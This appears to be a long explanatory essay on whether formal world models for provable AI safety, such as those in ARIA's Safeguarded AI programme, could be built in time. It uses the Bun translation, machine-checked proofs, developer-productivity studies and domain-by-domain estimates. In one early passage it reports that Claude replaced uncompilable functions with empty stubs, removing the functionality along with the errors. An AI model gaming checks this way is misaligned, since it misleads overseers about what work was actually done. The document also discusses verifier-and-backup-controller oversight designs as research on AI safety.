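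The first full draft did not run. The copies of Claude fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner accepted the translation once it passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms. The suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so it could test both the original and the translation.

Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, when functions would not compile, Claude was replacing them with empty stubs, which removed the functionality as well as the errors. Claude stopped within hours after Sumner told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it.

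Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. Three person-years cost $450,000 at Easterbrook's rate, so AI reduced the cost by almost two thirds and the calendar time by about 97%. Sumner's estimate may be low, since COCOMO II's default rate for automatic translation implies 19 person-years. Either way, the translation was a small job compared with developing the program, since writing one of this length from scratch would take about 245 person-years under COCOMO II's nominal ratings.

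Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the million checks missed, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a temporary number in the code that lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. In another, a line that looked the same in both languages ran in test builds, but the Rust compiler removed it from the released program. In a world model, a wrong limit like the first could make a dangerous state appear impossible.

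### When there is nothing to copy

In both cases, AI had a working program to imitate. Epoch AI says the original program, its documentation and the example tests "act as a precise specification". The builders of a model for a new domain can compare it only with measurements. If the model disagrees with a measurement, the error could be in the code, the equations or the data.

Climate modelers are in a better position because they already have models to copy. In 2024 Anthony Zhou, Linnia Hawkins and Pierre Gentine used GPT-4 to help translate the leaf photosynthesis code in CESM's land model from Fortran to Python. Modelers could check such a translation with the statistical test that Yuan and colleagues used.

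At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, translating a million-line climate model would cost about $310,000, compared with the $7.5 million in salaries that Easterbrook guessed for a rewrite. The actual cost would probably be higher, because climate models have no test suite like Bun's, each long test run needs a supercomputer, and few people know the old code well enough to explain a discrepancy. Still, a rewrite may now take less than the 50 person-years Easterbrook guessed, even though that guess looked too low for human programmers.

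Such a copy would still not be a formal world model, because it would have no proven limits on the errors in its cloud formulas.

AI systems can also write world models from rules and observations, but so far mainly for small, artificial worlds. WorldCoder (2024), an early example by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, wrote a Python program to predict what would happen in simple puzzle environments and revised the program when a prediction failed.

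In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the rules of ten games into programs, which a search algorithm then used to choose moves. In nine of the games, this method played at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The results are encouraging for domains with complete written rules, such as a contract or a railway signaling system, but no one has such rules for clouds or the human body.

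Another way to save labor is to train a network on weather data instead of writing equations. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) trained for about four weeks on 32 specialized chips and could then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading European physical model on most of the measures its developers tested. But its training data came from a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced by combining observations with its own hand-built model. GraphCast therefore depends on decades of other people's work that its training time does not include. Experts also cannot audit its assumptions, because it is a black-box simulator.

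### Proofs written by AI

AI may save the largest share of labor on formal proof, because a proof assistant checks every step no matter who wrote it. In September 2025, Math Inc. announced that its AI system, Gauss, had completed a machine-checked proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how often prime numbers occur. The work took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code in the proof assistant Lean. Mathematicians supplied an outline and expert guidance.

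In early 2026 the company reported that Gauss had also finished proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, at roughly 200,000 lines, about the length usually quoted for the first seL4 proof. But lines in different proof assistants are not equivalent. Mathematicians had also already proved the sphere-packing theorems on paper, whereas the seL4 team had to find the invariants for a new program while they were still changing it.

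Some evidence also comes from software. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described in 2026 how a colleague used Claude to convert the compression library zlib to Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. An auditor can read the theorem's statement in a minute without looking at the proof.

However, a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the statement too. Someone has to notice that the specification needs another requirement, on the format or size of the compressed data. Specifications also change during a proof, as they did on seL4. If AI took over the proof, people would still have to judge which changes altered the specification's meaning.

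### More code, fewer finished products

The examples so far are individual successes, reported mostly by people who wanted to show what AI could do. Studies of ordinary software work find smaller gains.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from 802 developers. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

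Some of that increase would have happened anyway. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and two alternative methods give smaller estimates. The company also did not limit spending on AI, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

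Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Climate models and weapons codes are more like the older repositories.

The extra code put pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews replaced much of the lost human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not fall suddenly, although He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

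*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar but weaker pattern in public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Changes with signs of AI authorship were less likely to receive human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

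In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The increases below are for people who used all three generations of tools, from line autocompletion to autonomous agents.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
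|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code rose by a factor of 17, but releases rose by only 30%, so estimating the savings from lines of code alone would greatly overstate them. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

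Releases are an imperfect measure, since one release may contain far more than another. The data also come from a period when the most capable tools were new. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain kept growing for at least nine months after a developer started using AI, so later studies may find larger effects.

### The limit set by the remaining work

The gap between coding and finished software follows a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. He was concerned with programs that only partly benefit from extra processors, but the arithmetic applies to any job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

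S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work 50 times faster. That part then takes 1.2% of the original project time, and the remaining 40% takes as long as before. The whole project takes 41.2% of the original time, so it is 2.4 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

| Share that AI accelerates | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
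|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

The 29% row corresponds to coding alone in COCOMO II's default breakdown. The two-thirds row fits a high-stakes model in which experiments, data and review take a third of the calendar time. Once AI does its part 50 times faster, more speed adds very little. Extending AI from 60% to 90% of the work helps far more, raising the overall speedup from 2.4x to 8.5x.

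Amdahl's formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, but the growing burden on reviewers suggests that it may increase. If the other 40% of the work grows by a quarter because there is more code to check, the overall gain in the example falls from 2.4 times to just under 2 times.

Demirer and colleagues use a stricter model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and their data suggest that the two are poor substitutes. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. If the earlier stage produced an unlimited amount while human effort at the next stage stayed fixed, the next stage's output would grow by a factor of

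(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. With θ at 0.6, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 36%. The limit is this low because the model assumes that programmers who no longer need to write code cannot help with the next stage. A project that retrained them as reviewers or experimenters could do better. Retraining may be easier for climate laboratories than for most employers, because the scientists who write their code also evaluate the results.

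### Experiments

Measuring the real system is the hardest part to speed up. AI cannot collect a ten-year record of ocean temperatures in less than ten years, and a better program would not have made the Idaho test reactor much faster to build.

AI could still reduce the number of new measurements that a team needs. A language model could do much of the literature search behind a model like the bacterial cell simulation, and look for published values that contradict each other. Software could then choose the experiment that would most narrow the model's limits.

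Detailed simulations can sometimes replace experiments, as they did for CliMA's cloud scheme, but someone has to validate those simulations as well.

### Specifications

People also have to decide which outcomes are acceptable. AI can translate a sentence into formal notation, but it has no authority to decide how much flood risk a town should accept in exchange for cheaper electricity. If officials take a year to agree, writing down the result faster saves almost none of the total time.

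AI could help people find mistakes in a draft specification. For instance, a program could search the world model for outcomes that meet the specification but differ as much as possible from one another, then show them to the officials. An outcome that nobody wants would reveal a missing requirement. This might replace months of abstract discussion with decisions about particular cases. However, the search cannot find harms that the world model leaves out.

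### Human audit

Reading AI-written code takes a lot of labor. The Bun translation added about a million lines. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 5,000 hours, or about 2.8 person-years. That is almost as much as the three person-years Sumner estimated for translating the program by hand. He read much of the code himself, and relied on the test suite and copies of Claude to review the rest.

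Auditors could check a random sample instead. If they found no errors in 3,000 lines, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one line in a thousand was wrong. In a million-line model, that would still allow up to about a thousand errors. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate overall quality, but it can't establish that a model is sound.

Shorter models would help much more. At the same pace of 200 lines an hour, a sound over-approximation with 5,000 lines takes 25 hours to read, so ten experts could each read all of it within a week. Even if they needed ten times as long, the total would be less than one and a half person-years. Builders could ask AI to search for the smallest model that is still precise enough for the proof, and use proof assistants to check any long calculations the model relies on.

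AI reviewers could take on more of the audit, and in the Bun project they found real bugs. But the same model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewers may have missed the kinds of mistakes the writers made. A team could use models from several developers and plant known errors in the code to measure how many each model finds. These steps would not be enough if the world model is meant to check an AI system that people do not yet trust. Letting that system, or a closely related one, approve the world model would assume the reliability that the proof is supposed to establish.

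## Whether formal world models could be built in time

According to the labor objection, a formal world model would arrive too late to make advanced AI safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Existing simulation models and knowledge bases are a fair guide to the labor that a formal world model would take.
2. A model used for safety proofs would have to cover about as much as they do.
3. Neither more staff nor AI can shorten the work enough.
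4. AI systems that need such a check will arrive within a few years.

How well each premise holds up depends on the domain, so an answer for an electricity grid may not apply to the human body.

### Whether past models are a fair comparison

The labor totals for past models include research, upkeep and features that a second team could largely skip, so CliMA's estimated 170 to 420 person-years is the better guide for a new climate model. But none of the totals includes the labor of a proof, and seL4's first proof took about nine times as much labor as the kernel itself.

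The total labor already spent on physics, biological modeling, brain mapping and proof tools is a poor guide to what a team modeling an electricity grid would need, because that team would not have to map the brain first. Some critics say experts have put millions of hours into these fields and that the results still fall far short of what a safety proof would need. The true total must be far higher. A million hours is about 550 person-years, so even five million hours is only about 2,700 person-years, less than Easterbrook's high estimate for one climate laboratory over 20 years.

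The critics' stronger point is that no company sells a self-driving car with a proof that it will never crash, even though companies have spent heavily on these cars and such a proof would be very valuable. If these proofs were practical, somebody would probably have produced one. Supporters can answer that proof used to be too expensive for most companies to attempt, and that narrower proofs exist, such as the one about ACAS X's instructions to pilots. But that proof covers only two aircraft and uses simple equations of motion, whereas a proof for a car would have to account for pedestrians.

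### How much a safety model has to cover

The safety specification determines how much of the world the model has to include. The original plan for Safeguarded AI, the ARIA program that Ammann now directs, gives an example. David Dalrymple, who wrote that plan in 2024, would require that

P(a person comes to harm with the AI system in control, and would not have if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

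This leaves out harms that would have happened anyway. A model for a hospital's scheduling system, for instance, would need to predict only the deaths that a different schedule would have prevented. But it would have to represent two histories, one with the AI system acting and one without it. Dalrymple also wants the models to cover "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm", which could require modeling a great deal of the world.

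A backup controller can shorten the period that the model has to cover. In one design in Dalrymple's plan, the AI system proposes an action, and a verifier checks whether a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. The verifier only has to show that recovery is possible after the next action, so it doesn't need to predict what the AI system will do later.

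This could greatly reduce the modeling needed for a machine that can stop safely. It would not help with actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a virus. The verifier also relies on the model at every step, so small errors still add up over a long deployment.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that proving an AI system safe in a world model only moves the problem, because whoever writes the proof must still convince everyone else that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program for testing software, says he likes formal verification. But he would rather people spent the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

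He is right that a proof adds no evidence about the world. Ammann's revised plan accepts much of this. She writes that as proofs become easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and she therefore wants better tools for auditing them. Reducing a safety problem to a set of assumptions is worthwhile if they are smaller and easier to check. A claim that a car's brakes always slow it by at least 5 meters per second squared is easier to test than a claim that its software is safe. For a model of human cells, checking the assumptions may be almost as hard as solving the original problem.

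Threat modeling also depends on assumptions about the world, some of which a team may never write down. The formal method requires the team to state them, but it takes far more labor. The choice between the two therefore depends on how many of the assumptions people can test.

### How the domains differ

Under Dalrymple's plan, a domain suits an early demonstration if scientists already understand it and can measure it in enough detail, and if small differences in starting conditions do not determine most of the outcome. There should already be a working method for running it, to serve as a baseline for measuring improvement. The main remaining difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". These conditions exclude most of the cases in which modelers spent decades on basic research.

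**Software** meets them best, because people wrote the system and can read its code. AI can already do part of the work. Ammann's program cites a 2025 test with 12,504 formal specifications, in which AI systems produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Current systems probably do better. But the test supplied the specifications, and somebody would have to write them for a real product.

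Models of the hardware are also incomplete. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which two companies can interpret differently. A proof about software also can't stop an employee from giving away a password. The program estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise predicts that better AI will remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verification.

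**Electricity grids** obey well-known physical laws, and their operators already simulate them. A small model can be enough for some claims. When a power station fails, the spinning generators that remain give up some of their stored energy to cover the gap, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The rate of the fall is about

f × P / (2E)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the lost power and E is the stored energy. Suppose that the frequency is 50 hertz, that no single failure removes more than 1.8 gigawatts, and that the generators always store at least 150 gigawatt-seconds. The average frequency then falls by at most about 0.3 hertz per second. If batteries replace all the lost power within 1.5 seconds, the frequency drops by less than half a hertz, whatever else is happening inside the power stations.

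A complete safety model would also need to cover voltage limits, overloaded lines and several failures at once. The operators would have to keep it current as people installed rooftop solar panels, and they would need bounds on demand, which depends on what millions of people do. Their individual choices partly cancel out, but not when everyone switches on the heating during the same cold spell.

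**Supply chains** have simple accounting rules, since tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus shipments. If a hospital never uses more than 100 doses of a drug a day and deliveries are never more than 14 days late, an extra 1,400 doses will prevent a shortage. The 14-day limit is hard to justify, because a factory fire or an export ban could cause a much longer delay. A company could still use the proof if it excluded such events from the guarantee and watched for them.

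Much of what a modeler needs to know about supply chains is not in textbooks. A start-up called HASH leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains for Ammann's program. Its team interviewed more than 80 industry workers, then built a library of mathematical models of their processes. The team is now working with companies to develop and test AI tools. The library is evidence that people can write such models without decades of research, but it does not yet show that they can prove strict limits on delays.

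**DNA screening** can mean two very different tasks. The easier one is to restrict a DNA synthesis machine to a list of sequences that experts have approved. The proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else, which requires no biology. But users would need approval for every new sequence, and there are about 10^60 possible sequences of just 100 letters. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof, a general difficulty that Ammann lists among the program's open problems.

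The harder task is to predict whether a new sequence could harm someone. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed requiring proof that it could not, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the calculation would involve quantum chemistry. The thousand years is rhetoric, but his assessment of the science is hard to dispute, since whole-cell models so far cover only single bacteria.

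Supporters suggest a cautious shortcut for viruses. A program would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus's genetic sequence if any pair might let the virus in. If human cells had 5,000 kinds of surface protein, a virus with 30 proteins would require 150,000 comparisons, far fewer than the calculations needed to simulate a body. The method would reject some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells. It would also need a proven limit on the error in each comparison, and would miss a toxin that harms people without entering their cells.

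**Human behavior** is the hardest case. Researchers can often predict averages over large groups, but they know of no strict limits on what one person will do after a conversation. A sound over-approximation would have to include everything the person is physically able to do. Some of those actions are disastrous, so no conversation could be proved safe. Supporters accept that the method does not suit chatbots, so it would not address many of the harms that people worry about most, including manipulation and fraud.

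A safety model for an approved list or a grid's response to one failure therefore does not need the scope of a climate model. Predicting the effects of new DNA or of an AI system's advice probably requires that much scope or more.

### Whether AI help comes soon enough

Supporters concede that people would have to produce formal models much faster than they ever have, and they expect AI to make this possible. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems would extract measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, find equations in scientific papers, and suggest changes to a model for people to review. Separate AI systems would search for proofs.

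Critics expect this help to come too late. They argue that AI as capable as a human expert would be like adding more experts, and many experts have already worked on these problems for decades without solving them. They think only AI far beyond human ability could transform the modeling, and that the dangerous systems would already exist by then.

Some of the missing work is writing down science that people already know but haven't had time to record, though the critics count all of it as research. AI can already help substantially with this part. AI systems have translated half a million lines of code in 11 days and written long machine-checked proofs, both tasks that used to take experts years. The critics' argument is stronger in biology, where the missing knowledge has to come from experiments that AI can't do much to speed up.

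Trust is a separate difficulty, because no program can check whether a new equation describes a real cell the way a proof assistant checks a proof. Ammann writes that her approach assumes AI can help a great deal without anyone trusting it blindly, but that the amount of help still depends on how reliable and well-behaved the systems are.

Faster AI progress does not clearly make it more or less likely that formal world models could be built in time, because AI would become both helpful and dangerous sooner. If AI becomes good at modeling grids three years before it becomes dangerous to let AI run them, a team has three years to use that help, but if both happen in the same year, it has almost no time. The length of that gap matters more than the date of either event, and nobody has measured it.

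### ARIA's program as a test

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is the most direct test so far of whether people can build such models on a deadline. It began in 2024 with £59 million, and The Next Web (2024) reported at the launch that the agency intended to demonstrate the idea in one domain by the end of the program. The agency wanted an AI system with a safety guarantee to outperform existing methods in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Electricity grids were an obvious candidate, since balancing supply and demand on Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23 (ARIA, 2024).

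Under the original plan, one group would build tools for checking proofs and a language for writing world models, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a budget of £14.2 million for the modeling software and its user interface alone, split among three to six teams over 27 to 30 months. Nine teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

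ARIA dropped the part about training AI systems first. It had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organization to do this work from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and later moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary skills anyway. He also says that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

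The program then canceled its next round of funding for grids, supply chains and other physical systems. Existing projects will continue to their planned end, and a few may be extended. The program explains that it had hoped to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose AI, assuming that developers might not make the riskiest systems openly available. Developers released them sooner than ARIA had expected. Ammann says the program also changed direction because the original plan depended on countries agreeing to use powerful AI only with this kind of check in place, an agreement she now considers unlikely to come in time.

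The money for applications now goes to cybersecurity. In May 2026 the program offered £20 million for three to six teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs, plus another team to attack the results. It has since announced eight projects with £22 million in funding. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose a harder target. They can therefore attempt more as AI improves, which would be difficult under a fixed five-year plan.

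Computing could take a larger share of the budget than it did in the older software projects, where salaries were by far the largest cost. Ammann's program expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost £1.6 million of a team's £2.5 to £3.5 million. Eight teams of three people would put in about 30 person-years over that period, slightly more than the 27 person-years the program now gives for verifying seL4.

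Dalrymple's favorite idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. The firewall would be valuable, but it would not need a model of the grid, and it would fall far short of the original goal of letting an AI system run the grid under a safety guarantee.

Ammann's program has produced few results so far, and it ends in late 2027. The first group of cybersecurity teams was due to start on September 1, 2026, and applications for the next group were due by October 31. The supply-chain project has produced models, but ARIA does not appear to have announced any physical system that runs under a proven guarantee. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for the new direction, still treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted proof can secure industrial software.

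This record supports the premise that time is short, because the people with the most reason to believe in the plan decided that AI was moving too fast for it. They did not report that the grid or supply-chain models were too hard to build, but they stopped before anyone could find out, so the record is only weak evidence about the labor required.

### Scenarios and deadlines

The table gives a rough range based on two estimates from climate modeling. Modelers in Paris suggested 1,000 person-years for an established model, and Easterbrook guessed that rewriting one would take 50. The table assumes 100 staff for the first and 10 for the second, all qualified and available from the first day. "AI help" means that AI does 60% of the work 50 times faster, which by Amdahl's formula makes the whole project about 2.4 times faster.

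| Assumptions | Years for 1,000 person-years | Years for 50 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 | 5 |
| AI help | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| AI help, but the remaining work grows by a quarter | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| No AI help, and upkeep takes 10% a year | Never | 6.9 |
| AI help, and upkeep takes 10% a year | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| AI help, plus two years for final approval | 6.1 | 4.1 |

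With upkeep at 10% a year and no AI help, a team of 100 would never finish the larger model, because maintaining it would take all 100 people. In the row with AI help, AI speeds up the upkeep as much as the building.

The last row matters for any model that an authority has to approve. The F-35's simulator spent about three years at this stage, so two years is not an extreme assumption. Those two years nearly double the total for the smaller model.

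Assuming a staff of 100 from the first day is optimistic, since typical weapons-code teams had 15 to 30 people. With a staff of 30, the larger model would take 33 years, or about 14 with AI help. Copies of an AI system could fill some of the jobs, but people would still have to review the model and run the experiments.

Splitting the work by domain would help more than enlarging one team. Twenty separate models of 50 person-years each also add up to 1,000 person-years, but if 20 teams of ten worked at the same time with AI help, they could all finish in about two years. This works only if the domains are nearly independent. Dalrymple's plan includes an example of two that are not, in which a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Someone would have to describe that connection and prove that both models handle it correctly.

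Money is a smaller obstacle. At Easterbrook's rate of $150,000 per person-year, salaries would come to $150 million for the larger model and $7.5 million for the smaller one, though computing and experiments could add a great deal to either. For a company that spent $10 billion a year on AI, $150 million would be 1.5% of one year's budget. An AI system that cut the £7 billion annual cost of balancing the British grid by 2% would save £140 million a year, or $182 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is more than the larger model's salaries. ARIA's whole budget of £59 million would pay for about 510 person-years at the same rates, if none of it were spent on computers.

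Suppose both projects start in January 2027. With AI help, the smaller model would be ready in early 2029 and the larger one in early 2031. Two years of approval would move those dates to 2031 and 2033. Without AI help, the dates would be 2032 and 2037, even if upkeep took no time. A team that had to wait for ARIA's tools would start about a year later.

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by decades, so no single date can serve as the deadline. Expectations also seem to have changed between the two versions of ARIA's plan. In 2024 Dalrymple's plan allowed up to 15 years, or until about 2039, to reduce the risk from hostile AI to an acceptable level. Both models would be ready by then with AI help, and even without it if upkeep stayed low. In 2026 Ammann asked whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Only the smaller model could be ready by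 the end of 2030, and only if approval took less than two years.

The deadline also depends on who controls access to the domain. A grid operator can keep AI systems away from the controls until the model is ready, so a delay costs money but need not make anyone less safe. Nobody can hold back an openly available AI system in the same way, and a finished model of the grid would not stop someone from using one to attack the grid from outside. A verified firewall may therefore be more urgent than a model of the grid.
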